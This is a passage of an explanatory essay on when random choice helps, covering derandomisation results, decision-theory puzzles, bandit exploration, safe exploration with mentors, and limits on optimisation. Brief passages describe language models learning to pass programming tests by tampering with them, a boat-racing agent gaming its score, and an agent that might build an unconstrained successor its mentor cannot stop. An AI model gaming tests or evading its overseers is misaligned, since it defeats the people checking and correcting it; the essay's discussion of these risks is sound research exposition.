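Real inputs often have patterns that defeat a simple rule. Quicksort puts a list in order by picking one item, the pivot, separating the smaller items from the larger ones, then repeating this on both groups. If the program always picks the first item and the list is already in order, every split puts all the remaining items on one side. Sorting 1,000 items then takes nearly 500,000 comparisons, against about 11,000 on average with random pivots. This can happen without malice, because people often sort lists that are already in order. A deterministic rule that picks the middle item handles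 sorted lists well, in line with Yudkowsky's advice, but some other pattern will defeat that rule.

Engineers have a further reason to care about every input. A sorting routine that works on all lists can go into any program. If it works only for lists from a certain probability distribution, nobody can tell from a single list whether that condition holds, and every program that calls the routine needs a corresponding assumption about its own inputs. Yudkowsky answers that designers should do the hard work of forming a realistic distribution, since the real world is neither adversarial nor purely random. That suits a system built for one purpose, but is much less practical for a component that other people will use in ways its designer never considered.

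A Bayesian who tries to avoid worst-case reasoning by starting from a very broad distribution can end up needing an algorithm that is right on every input. Under the Solomonoff prior, for example, an input is more probable the shorter the program that generates it. Suppose a fast algorithm makes mistakes and some other short program is always right. Then a third short program can run the two side by side and output the first input on which they disagree. The prior gives that input a substantial probability, so an algorithm with a small enough average error under this prior cannot make any mistakes.

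### P versus BPP in late 2026

P versus BPP is the formal question of whether random numbers ever make a slow problem quick. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the class that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error on each input. Repeating the run and taking a majority vote can make that chance as small as desired. Every problem in P is also in BPP, but as of early December 2026 nobody has proved whether the two classes are equal. If Yudkowsky's principle were as obvious as the averaging proof, one would expect an easy proof that they are.

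Mathematicians and AI systems have removed the need for random numbers from several famous algorithms this year. In June five researchers did so for a parallel method of pairing people with willing partners, a problem that had been open since the 1980s (Aaronson, 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). In October OpenAI released what Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, calls a "full derandomization" of computation whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A Lean proof, which a computer can check, followed (Computational Complexity, 2026, *Complexity and Lean*). Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, ranks the OpenAI result among the great conjectures of the field "short of P=BPP".

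In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a deterministic method for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects a whole network, in time proportional to the network's size. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, only a randomised method had been that fast before, and the main ideas for the new method came from an OpenAI model.

These results fit Jaynes's remark that a non-randomised method exists but takes more thinking. They also show how much more it can take, since specialists had failed to solve the problems for decades and the new network method only matches the randomised one.

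Polynomial identity testing is the best-known problem that still separates the two approaches. The task is to decide whether a formula built from additions and multiplications, such as $(x+y)(x-y) - x^2 + y^2$, always equals zero. A randomised program puts in random numbers and checks whether the result is zero. If the formula has degree 100 and isn't identically zero, numbers drawn from a million values will make it zero with probability at most 1 in 10,000, so two tries leave at most a one-in-100-million chance of error. This test runs in polynomial time, while the best known deterministic algorithms for the general problem take exponential time, according to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026).

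In 2004, Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo showed that a fast deterministic test is hard to find because finding one would also prove at least one of two major conjectures about problems that no small circuit can solve. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved one of these conjectures, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November 2026. Finding a fast test would therefore no longer have to involve a breakthrough of that kind, but the proofs don't by themselves provide a polynomial-time test.

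A proof that P equals BPP might not vindicate Yudkowsky's view of randomness either. The expected route is to build a pseudo-random generator with very short seeds, run the randomised algorithm once for each seed and take a majority vote. The resulting algorithm would be deterministic, but its designer would know no more about the inputs than before. The algorithm would work because the generator's output was patternless enough to replace real random numbers.

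### Bargains and experiments

Random draws can also be useful when there is neither an opponent nor a hard computation. Suppose a seller values a painting at \$800 and a buyer values it at \$1,000 but has only \$500, so no ordinary sale is possible. They can instead agree that the buyer pays \$450 for a 50 per cent chance of getting the painting. On average the buyer gains \$500 − \$450 = \$50, and the seller gains \$450 − \$400 = \$50. The averaging proof still holds for each of them separately. The buyer would prefer to get the painting for \$450 every time, and the seller would prefer to keep both the painting and the money. The lottery helps because neither would accept the outcome the other prefers.

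They could replace the coin with an event both consider 50 per cent likely, such as rain next Tuesday. But then, unlike with a fair coin, each has to reveal what they believe and trust the other to be honest about it.

Fisher recommended randomised trials as a guard against hidden differences between subjects. They also spare people from having to trust each other's judgement. If the staff of a job-training scheme choose who takes part, they may pick the keenest applicants, and higher earnings afterwards may reflect keenness rather than training. A random draw can still produce unequal groups by luck, but it prevents a systematic link between the staff's judgement and the result, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck alone is likely to produce.

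### The absent-minded driver

A random draw can also beat every fixed plan when the agent can't coordinate with itself. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the standard example in 1997. A driver going home at night faces two turnings that look identical, and at the second won't remember passing the first. Taking the first turning leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. Taking the second leads home, worth 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1.

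The driver would like to pass the first turning and take the second, but can't follow that plan because the two look the same. The only fixed plans are to turn off whenever there is a turning, which is worth 0, and always to drive on, which is worth 1. If the driver instead drives on with probability $p$ at each turning, the expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. The driver ends up in the dangerous area with probability 1/3, at home with probability 2/9 and at the motel with probability 4/9. The plan works only because the driver makes a new random draw at each turning. Tossing a coin once before setting out to choose between the two fixed plans is worth at most 1. If the driver's random number generator restarted from the same seed at each turning, it would produce the same result both times, so the driver would never get home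 and the plan would be worth only 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein were interested in what happens when the driver reaches a turning and thinks again. Under the plan, the driver always reaches the first turning and reaches the second two times in three, so the chance that this is the first is $1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5$. Suppose the driver keeps that figure and recalculates the best probability for the rest of the journey, including any later turning. The expected payoff is now

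$$\tfrac35(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac25(4 - 3p),$$

which is highest at $p = 1/3$. The driver has learned nothing unexpected and yet wants to abandon the plan.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that this calculation gives the driver too much control. At any one turning, the driver decides only what to do there, and should assume that the plan applies at the other. Turning off is then worth 4 if this is the second turning and 0 if it is the first, which averages 1.6. Driving on is worth 1 at the second turning. At the first it is worth 2, because the driver will next turn off for 4 a third of the time and otherwise reach the motel for 1. That also averages 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. On this analysis, the random draw is stable as well as better than any fixed plan, which makes this case a cleaner counterexample than those that need an opponent.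 The draw is still a substitute for memory, since a driver who could remember passing the first turning would get 4.

### Death in Damascus and the merchant's coin

The wiki entry *Death in Damascus* lists the driver as a related problem, because both agents are looking for a policy they won't want to abandon. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced this puzzle about a predictor in 1978. A man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him they have an appointment tomorrow. Death's book already names the place, either Damascus or Aleppo, and Death predicts very accurately where people will go. If the man goes to the other city, he will live.

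What he should do depends on how he calculates expected utility. Let $s$ be a possible state of the world, such as Death being in Aleppo. Evidential decision theory weights each state by its probability given that the agent acts in a certain way, while causal decision theory uses a probability that ignores any link the act doesn't cause:

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(a,s), \qquad U(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

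Under the evidential formula, going to either city means almost certain death. Under the causal formula, the man's choice can't affect Death's location, so he should go to the city where Death is less likely to be. But as soon as he leans towards Aleppo, he has evidence that Death predicted Aleppo, and Damascus looks better. Leaning towards Damascus reverses the evidence, so he never settles on a city.

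Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper "Dicing with Death" adds a merchant who offers, for a small fee, to toss a fair coin that even Death can't predict. The man would go to Aleppo on heads and stay in Damascus on tails. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out Ahmed's argument with survival worth 10 units and a fee of $\Delta$. Averaged over heads and tails, the payoffs are:

| Act | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
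|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |
| Pay for the coin | 5 − Δ | 5 − Δ |

Let $q$ be the man's probability that Death is in Aleppo. The causal values of going and staying are $10(1-q)$ and $10q$. These sum to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, while the coin is worth only $5 - \Delta$. Causal decision theory therefore never recommends the coin, however small the fee. This is the averaging proof with a fee added. Ahmed considers the result absurd, since the coin raises the man's chance of survival from almost nothing to a half. Under evidential decision theory, he should pay. If Death predicts deliberate choices with 99 per cent accuracy, choosing either city without the coin is worth 0.1, so the man should accept any fee below 4.9.

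Functional decision theory also supports tossing the coin. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) propose that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, counting every place where something runs or models that procedure. Death's forecast models the procedure, so Death will be waiting in Aleppo if the procedure outputs "Aleppo", but can only guess if it outputs "toss the coin". The theory is incomplete because, as Levinstein and Soares acknowledge, it still needs an account of what would follow if a procedure gave an output that it logically cannot give.

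Defenders of causal decision theory have questioned the story itself. Lu argues that someone has to explain how Death can foresee a deliberate choice but not a coin, and that the intuition in favour of paying weakens once they do. *Dicing with death*, a 2017 commentary by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, starts from what happens when the man can't make up his mind. Something in his head must eventually break the deadlock, and it may work like a coin that costs nothing. The outcome then depends on what Death can predict. In Schwarz's figures, rewritten here with the fee as $\Delta$, the average payoffs are:

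| What Death can predict | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the deadlock's outcome | 5 | 5 − Δ |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The deadlock's outcome only | 0 | 5 − Δ |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Only the third row supports Ahmed. Schwarz argues that even there a causal agent wouldn't settle into indecision, because an agent that knows its indecision is fatal will see either city, or the coin, as an improvement. It wouldn't settle on the coin either. Once it is sure that it will pay for the coin, Death no longer has a useful forecast, and going straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival without paying, so no choice is stable. Schwarz finds this awkward but not clearly wrong, and tests the intuition by supposing that the man must lose both arms to use the coin. If he is about to do that, walking to Aleppo does look better. Schwarz also notes that if decision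 theory has to pick one of these unstable states, resolving to toss the coin scores highest.

The instability can also cost a causal agent money. In a version from *Death in Damascus*, the man chooses a city and at the same time decides whether to pay \$1 for a ticket that pays \$11 if he survives. If he gives himself an even chance of surviving, he values the ticket at \$5.50 and buys it. Having chosen his city, he concludes that Death is there too and sells the ticket back for a cent. He has predictably lost 99 cents. If he chose by tossing a coin that Death couldn't foresee, his chance of survival really would be a half, and he would have no reason to sell so cheaply.

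### A predictor who punishes randomising

Unpredictability doesn't always help against a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, box A holds \$100 (in Lu's version) and box B holds either \$1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only B. A reliable predictor has already put the million in B if it expected the agent to take only B. A causal agent takes both, because its choice can't change the contents and the two boxes together always hold \$100 more than B alone. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an evidential agent values taking only B at \$990,000 and taking both at \$10,100, so it takes only B, as does a functional agent.

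An agent can exploit the predictor by choosing at random. Suppose the predictor can foresee the agent's probabilities but not its draws, and puts the million in B if the agent is more likely than not to take only that box. An agent that takes only B with a probability of 51 per cent then gets the million every time and the extra \$100 49 per cent of the time, for an average of \$1,000,049. Nozick ruled this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves B empty if it expects the agent to randomise.

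Under that rule, none of the three theories supports tossing a coin between the two choices. For a causal agent, the toss is worth \$50 less than taking both boxes, whatever is in B. For an evidential agent, if the predictor is also 99 per cent accurate about who will toss a coin, the toss is worth about \$10,050, compared with \$990,000 for taking only B. A functional agent rejects the toss for much the same reason, because the predictor leaves B empty when the agent's procedure outputs "toss a coin". Death uses an accurate forecast to catch the traveller, so the traveller gains by spoiling the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, tossing a coin probably forfeits the million dollars, because the predictor puts the money in B only for people it expects to take B alone.

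## Random exploration in learning systems and the harm it can do

A learning agent usually has to take an action to find out what that action is worth, and it sees only the result of the action it took. This is the situation in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Newcomb's agent, by contrast, knows what the boxes can hold before it chooses, and the weighted majority program learned the truth in every round whatever it answered.

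A learning agent that always takes the action that looks best can stay wrong forever about which action is best. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulate three actions that succeed 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. The agent starts with an estimate of 50 per cent for each. If it tries the third action first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that action rises to 75 per cent while the others stay at 50, so it tries the third again. Unless a run of failures soon pulls that estimate below 50, it will settle near 70 per cent, and the agent will never collect the data that would show the other two actions are better.

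According to *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025), a "greedy" learner of this kind succeeds when its background knowledge lets it recognise a poor action from that action's own results. If the agent above had known that one of the three actions succeeds 90 per cent of the time, it could have inferred from a long record of 70 per cent that it should try another. But almost any reasonable method learns well on such problems.

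The averaging proof still holds if the value of an action includes what the agent will learn from it. Switching from the third action to the first would bring 200 extra successes over the next 1,000 steps, so trying the first action a few times is worthwhile. An agent that could calculate the value of those trials would make them deliberately, without choosing at random. But *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) points out that this calculation is often infeasible even in very simple environments. Random exploration is a substitute that takes much less computation.

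### Epsilon-greedy, Boltzmann and Thompson

The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If it is below a small number ε, such as 0.1, pick any action, with the same chance for each.
3. Otherwise take the action with the highest estimate.
4. Use the reward to update the estimate for the action taken.

The agent keeps trying every action, so all its estimates eventually become accurate. But unless ε shrinks, it also keeps making random moves after it has nothing left to learn. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) recommends an ε roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the planned number of steps, so an agent with a thousand times as many steps explores about a tenth as often.

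Boltzmann exploration, as defined in *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014), uses the same temperature formula as language models but applies it to estimated rewards. Some versions lower the temperature over time. The version in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) makes the temperature inversely proportional to the logarithm of the step number, which roughly halves it between step 100 and step 10,000.

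*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) shows why the temperature schedule is hard to choose. Suppose the average rewards of two actions differ by Δ. For the total loss to grow only logarithmically with the step number $t$, which is about the best any method can do, the inverse temperature has to grow roughly as fast as $\ln t/\Delta$. But for any schedule that keeps the inverse temperature above $2\ln t$ from the start, there is some problem on which the agent can get stuck on the worse action. When Δ is below one half, $\ln t/\Delta$ is already greater than $2\ln t$, so a schedule fast enough for that problem is too fast for some other one.

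Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, accounts for how much evidence supports each estimate. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's success rate. At each step it draws one rate from each distribution, takes the action with the highest drawn rate, and updates that action's distribution with the result.

Russo and colleagues compare the methods using an example in which an agent has tried two actions 1,000 times each and a third only five times. The table adds Boltzmann exploration at a temperature of 0.1, applied to the observed success rates.

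| Action | Successes | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Boltzmann | Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 of 1,000 | 93.3% | 78.7% | 82% |
| Second | 400 of 1,000 | 3.3% | 10.7% | about 0 |
| Third | 2 of 5 | 3.3% | 10.7% | 18% |

The second and third actions have the same success rate so far, and the first two methods treat them alike. But the second is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third has been tried only five times and still has an 18 per cent chance of being better than the first. Thompson sampling chooses each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best.

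An agent can also explore without randomness. One deterministic method adds a bonus to each action's estimate and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, for example $\sqrt{\ln t / n}$ after $n$ trials. In the table's example the totals are about 0.69, 0.49 and 1.63, so the agent tries the third action next. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the benefit comes from knowing what to try. Random draws have a practical advantage when results arrive late. If a website must serve 1,000 visitors before it gets any results, the deterministic rule shows the third option to all of them, while Thompson sampling shows it to about 180.

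### Random draws in the training of language models

Reinforcement learning of language models depends on sampling tokens at a nonzero temperature. In a common method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. Without random sampling, the answers would be nearly identical and get the same score, leaving no better or worse answers to learn from.

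If the model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, a batch of 16 answers contains a success about 28 per cent of the time and a batch of 64 about 73 per cent. If it almost never solves the problem, sampling more answers won't help at any practical scale. Success also tends to make the model's answers more alike, which leaves less variety for later training. Some developers counter this with the bonus for unpredictability that Pitis analyses.

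Sampling produces bad strategies as well as good ones. If one answer in a thousand passes a programming test by tampering with it, a million answers will include about a thousand such passes, and training will reinforce them unless the scorer detects the tampering. A bad sample only results in a low score when the model is writing text in isolation, but it can do much more harm if the model is operating real equipment or accounts as it learns.

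### Walking beside a cliff

Suppose an agent with ε = 0.1 walks along a cliff and can move in four directions, one of which takes it over the edge. On each step it has a 10 per cent chance of making a random move, and a quarter of those moves are fatal. The risk is therefore 2.5 per cent per step and about 22 per cent over ten steps, even if the agent has already learned where the cliff is.

A standard teaching example tests this by having an agent cross a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, with ten squares of cliff between them. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping into the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 steps, while a detour along the top of the grid takes 17.

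Two learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, choose different routes. Both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in square $s$. After each step the agent moves this estimate a little towards a target, which consists of the reward $r$ it has just received plus the value of the square $s'$ where it has arrived:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + Q(s',a').$$

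Q-learning values the new square by the best action available there. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, which is sometimes a random one. Consider a square beside the cliff from which the shortest route costs 11 more points. Moving right is worth −11, moving up or left −13, and stepping off −113, since the agent loses 100 and then needs another 13 steps. Q-learning values this square at −11. Sarsa's target averages

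$$0.925(-11) + 0.05(-13) + 0.025(-113) \approx -13.7.$$

Each edge square therefore looks nearly 3 points worse under Sarsa, and over ten squares this adds up to more than the 4 points lost by taking the detour. Sarsa learns to take the detour, while Q-learning learns to walk along the edge. In the usual run of the experiment with ε = 0.1, the Q-learning agent loses about 50 points per crossing and the Sarsa agent about 25.

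Q-learning's estimates are correct for an agent that never moves at random, but this agent does so on a tenth of its steps. If an engineer removed the random moves after training, the edge route would be the better one. Sarsa takes the safer route only because of the random moves, so it also ends up on the edge if ε gradually falls to zero. Both agents learn about the cliff by falling off it, which they can do only because the experiment puts them back at the start.

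### Traps, and guarantees that assume there are none

A trap is a state from which an agent can never recover the value it has lost. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example. In one possible world, action *a* gives a reward of 1 every time, and action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in risks falling into the trap on its first move. If it starts with *b* with probability $x$, then over $T$ steps it loses $xT$ on average in the first world and $(1-x)T$ in the second, so its average loss is at least $T/2$ in one of them. Tossing a coin minimizes the worst-case average loss, but the agent still loses half of what it could have earned on average.

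Theorists measure such losses as regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward the best policy for the same world would have got. They usually count a learner as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average loss per step shrinks to zero. No method can achieve this in both of Kosoy's worlds, so most proofs leave traps out. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others divide the agent's run into episodes and reset the world after each one, or don't count mistakes from earlier episodes against the agent.

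These assumptions suit video games but are dangerous as a guide to building agents for the real world, because a method designed to learn well in many different trap-free worlds has to try everything. Kosoy observes that such methods eventually enter every trap they encounter, and gives spacecraft and surgery as settings where that would be unacceptable.

### Curiosity killed the cat

Asymptotic optimality is a more lenient standard. It requires only that the agent eventually do as well as anyone could from wherever it has ended up. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, since no other policy would help it any more. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under an assumption about the environment, an agent guaranteed to meet even this standard will be destroyed or incapacitated.

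Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_t)$ be the average future reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_t$, with later rewards counting for less, and let $V^*_\nu(h_t)$ be the most that any policy could get from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

$$V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t) \to 0$$

in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could work out. For the weak version, only the running average of this gap has to go to zero.

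The theorem also assumes that, in the real world, the agent's prospects never converge to the maximum reward, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. "Inaccessible" means that from some time on, no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so limited that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried.

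The proof relies on the fact that the agent can rule out very little. Suppose it has pressed an unmarked button ten times and never presses it again.

1. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in that world the eleventh press brings the maximum reward forever.
2. The agent has no evidence against that world, because it has never pressed the button an eleventh time.
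3. In that world, by leaving the button alone, the agent falls short of the best policy forever. It is then not asymptotically optimal.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore press again, and the same argument applies after every later press.

If each press carries at least some fixed risk of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving goes to zero as the presses continue. With a risk of one in a million, about 5 per cent of agents would survive three million presses. The No Heaven assumption matters at step 3, because an agent already getting almost the maximum reward would have nothing to gain from the button. Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time would face the same outcome even without this assumption.

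The theorem applies equally to an agent that explores on a fixed timetable, so the harm does not come from random draws. A version of Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal and falls under a slightly weaker form of the result. Epsilon-greedy does not meet the theorem's optimality requirement in general environments, because with ε = 1/t it can miss patterns that appear only at exponentially spaced steps.

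The result has limits. It sets no date, so the destruction might come long after anyone has stopped using the agent. "Incapacitated" can also be harmless: a chess program that has no way to destroy itself has lost nothing. Most importantly, a designer can give up the requirement. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that gets 0.5 per step from a familiar action, while another action pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, if that date ever comes. After the second action has failed at step 100, the agent gives the date only one chance in 103 of ever arriving. With a reward one step later counting for 0.9 as much, another try is worth at most

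$$\tfrac{102}{103}(0.45) + \tfrac{1}{103}(1) \approx 0.455,$$

compared with 0.5 for the familiar action. A Bayesian agent therefore stops exploring, and misses out if the date was going to come after all. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would make him fly, and never checked. In a world with traps, declining to find out some things looks like the sensible choice, and it means accepting that one may never act optimally.

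### Exploring only where it is safe

Restricting which actions the draw can pick can make random exploration safer. In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) change epsilon-greedy so that it draws its random moves only from actions that a set of safety rules allows. In a road-crossing game, for example, one rule forbids moving up when a car is close above. The lighter version checks only the random moves. The stricter one also checks the move with the highest estimate and, if the rules forbid it, substitutes a random allowed move. On the cliff, a rule against stepping off would cut the 2.5 per cent risk to zero.

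In the experiments, the rules made learning faster as well as safer, because the agent had fewer bad moves to try. Deducting a point for each collision worked less well, and an agent has to collide before it can learn from the penalty. A rule about cars identifies a terrible move without identifying the best way across the road, so the agent can still learn by choosing randomly among the remaining moves. This answers the objection that an agent able to remove the terrible options could just choose the best one. The method's weakness is that somebody has to foresee the danger. The rules also apply only to the next move, and if they forbid every action, the agent chooses randomly from all of them.

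An agent trained in simulation can fall off the cliff repeatedly without doing real harm, then start work with ε at zero. This is often the best approach for driving and robotics. It fails for hazards that the simulator leaves out, which tend to be the ones its builders didn't know about. If the agent has to keep learning after it leaves the simulator, its exploration can cause real harm.

Exploration aimed at what the agent doesn't know wastes fewer trials than epsilon-greedy, but it doesn't make the agent safe, because untried traps are among the things it doesn't know about. Cohen and colleagues tested Thompson sampling and two methods that explore wherever they expect to learn most, on a ten-by-ten grid where each square held a trap with probability 0.2. The agents explored until they fell into a trap, and then lost 30 points on every step from then on.

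### Asking a mentor first

Their own agent, Mentee, uses the same kind of curiosity to decide when to ask for help. The more it expects to learn from watching a mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control for a while. The mentor has to be safe but doesn't have to be good at the task. In the experiment, the mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7 per cent of its steps, and averaged over 20 runs it outperformed the mentor and the three other agents. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and its chance of asking for help falls to zero. They don't prove that it is safe, since it can still walk into a trap when it believes it already knows what to do.

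Kosoy's agent checks those moments as well. It keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how its advisor behaves, and proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each stretch of time, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, as in Thompson sampling.
2. At each step it works out the best action under that hypothesis.
3. If some hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take this action, the agent lets the advisor act instead.
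4. It updates its probabilities on what it sees and strikes out any hypothesis that has become very improbable.

In the example with actions *a* and *b*, the agent asks the advisor on its first step. The advisor takes *a*, which rules out the world in which *a* is the trap. With that one question, the agent avoids losing half of everything it could gain, and it never has to ask again.

The guarantee requires an advisor who never enters traps and who takes the best action with at least some minimum probability. If the agent plans over about $H$ steps, the number of questions it asks grows like $H^{1/4}$ and the regret like $H^{3/4}$. Planning 10,000 times as far ahead therefore multiplies the questions by only ten and cuts the average loss per step to a tenth. Kosoy's proof covers only worlds with a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true, which is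 a much simpler setting than a spacecraft's.

The newest work in this line drops the finite list. In 2020 Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that judged its plans by pessimistic models of the world and deferred to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect more simply. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Once it has a long record of good rewards, it believes it has little to gain from trying anything unprecedented and might receive −L. When the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

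If the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving −L from now on, its expected value is at most $1 - (L+1)p$. It therefore hands control to a mentor by the time $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is one in 500 if L is 999. It also hands over at random for stretches, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, to learn from what mentors do. This random exploration avoids most of the danger because chance determines only when the agent asks, and the mentor chooses the action.

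Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret relative to its best mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps. They also prove that the agent, while acting on its own, will never be the first to cause a given catastrophe, provided that L is large enough for the length of the shortest program that can recognise that catastrophe. Each extra bit in that program doubles the L required, which greatly loosens the limit on regret because the limit grows with the square of L. The agent also hands control to its mentors frequently for a very long time. If a reward one step later counts for 99 per cent as much, the schedule in the proof puts the mentors in charge about 70 per cent of the time at the millionth step, and about 4 per cent at the trillionth.

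No one can run the agent in the theorem, because no computer can calculate its beliefs exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that a practical version couldn't tell good novelty from bad, so if success requires something no mentor has achieved, the handcuffs may block that too. The agent might also build a successor without handcuffs, which a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop.

### How well language-model agents explore

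A language model behaves randomly at any temperature above zero, but this doesn't ensure that an agent built on it will explore well. Arumugam and Griffiths found that several recent designs explored poorly even on simple tasks. One relied on randomly varying which past attempts went into the prompt, and another had the model write itself advice after each attempt.

Their alternative has language models carry out a version of Thompson sampling in words. In the word-guessing game Wordle, one model reads a written summary of what the agent does and doesn't know, and proposes a target word that fits. A second model plays as if that word were the answer. After the game, a third revises the summary. The main difference from adding noise at every step is that the agent keeps the same hypothesis for a whole attempt. If a reward lies at the end of ten particular moves with four choices each, uniform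 random moves find it about once in a million attempts, while an agent that supposes the reward is there can go straight there.

This design explored considerably better than the others on tasks where exploration mattered most, but its performance depended heavily on the underlying model. In one environment where actions had partly random effects, regret grew linearly with GPT-4o but matched the classical algorithm with o1-mini. Performance got worse again as the environments grew. These results show that a model can produce varied text without systematically testing what it doesn't know, but they don't show how well current agents explore, because both models date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026.

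### What a random act can't reveal

All these methods assume that when an agent takes an action at random, it learns what would happen if it chose that action deliberately. This is true of a slot machine, whose odds are the same whatever the reason for pulling the lever. The assumption can fail when something responds to the agent's policy. A shop's pricing agent might halve a price on one random day in a hundred and see sales triple as customers stock up. If it then halved the price permanently, customers would have no reason to stock up, so sales would no longer triple.

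Newcomb's problem is an extreme case. Suppose the predictor fills box B according to the agent's probabilities and can't foresee its random draws. An epsilon-greedy agent that starts out favouring both boxes finds B empty every time. It gets \$100 when it takes both and nothing when a random draw makes it take only B. From these accurate data, however many it collects, the agent will learn that taking B alone is worthless, even though B would contain a million dollars if it changed its policy. An agent that starts out favouring B alone also gets misleading data, because it earns an extra \$100 whenever a random draw makes it take both boxes, but adopting that as its policy would empty B.

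Agents that reason about themselves have an additional reason to explore randomly. Evidential decision theory uses the conditional probabilities $P(s \mid a)$, and calculating them requires dividing by $P(a)$. If the agent can predict with certainty that it won't take $a$, then $P(a)$ is zero and the conditional probability is undefined. Epsilon-greedy exploration with $k$ actions gives every action a probability of at least $\varepsilon/k$, so $P(a)$ is never zero.

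But the number it produces may describe the wrong thing. Let $r$ be the share of the occasions on which the agent takes $a$ because of a random draw. The value it learns for $a$ is then

$$r\,U_{\text{random}} + (1-r)\,U_{\text{deliberate}},$$

where the two terms are the average results of taking $a$ by accident and on purpose. For an action that the agent never chooses deliberately, $r$ is 1, and the second term drops out however long the agent explores. Recording which actions were random makes the gap visible without filling it. To learn what a deliberate choice would bring, the agent has to change its policy for long enough that others respond to the change, or else work out the answer from a model of how they would respond.

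## Random draws as a limit on how hard a machine optimises

An agent that has explored enough to know exactly what every action scores can still do harm, because the score may not measure what its makers want. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a learning agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets. It lost every race but scored about 20 per cent more than it would have by winning.

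In ordinary play, the score was a fair measure of how well a player was racing. The score failed as a measure in the lagoon, where the agent ended up because it was searching for the highest score. A less thorough search might have missed the trick. Some researchers have therefore proposed limiting how hard a machine optimises its proxy objective, and a random draw is one way to do that.

### Why noise alone gives no guarantee

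The crude version of the idea is to feed random numbers into a powerful system's decision loop to keep it from drifting from its intended aims. Supporters reason that even a very intelligent system can't predict truly random numbers, so it can't plan around them.

The system here has no opponent trying to guess its next move, which is the situation where unpredictability helps. Random numbers contain no information about what the makers intended, so they push the system off a good course as readily as off a bad one. If the boat steered at random on a tenth of its steps, it would still head for the lagoon on the rest and correct for each random turn on the next step.

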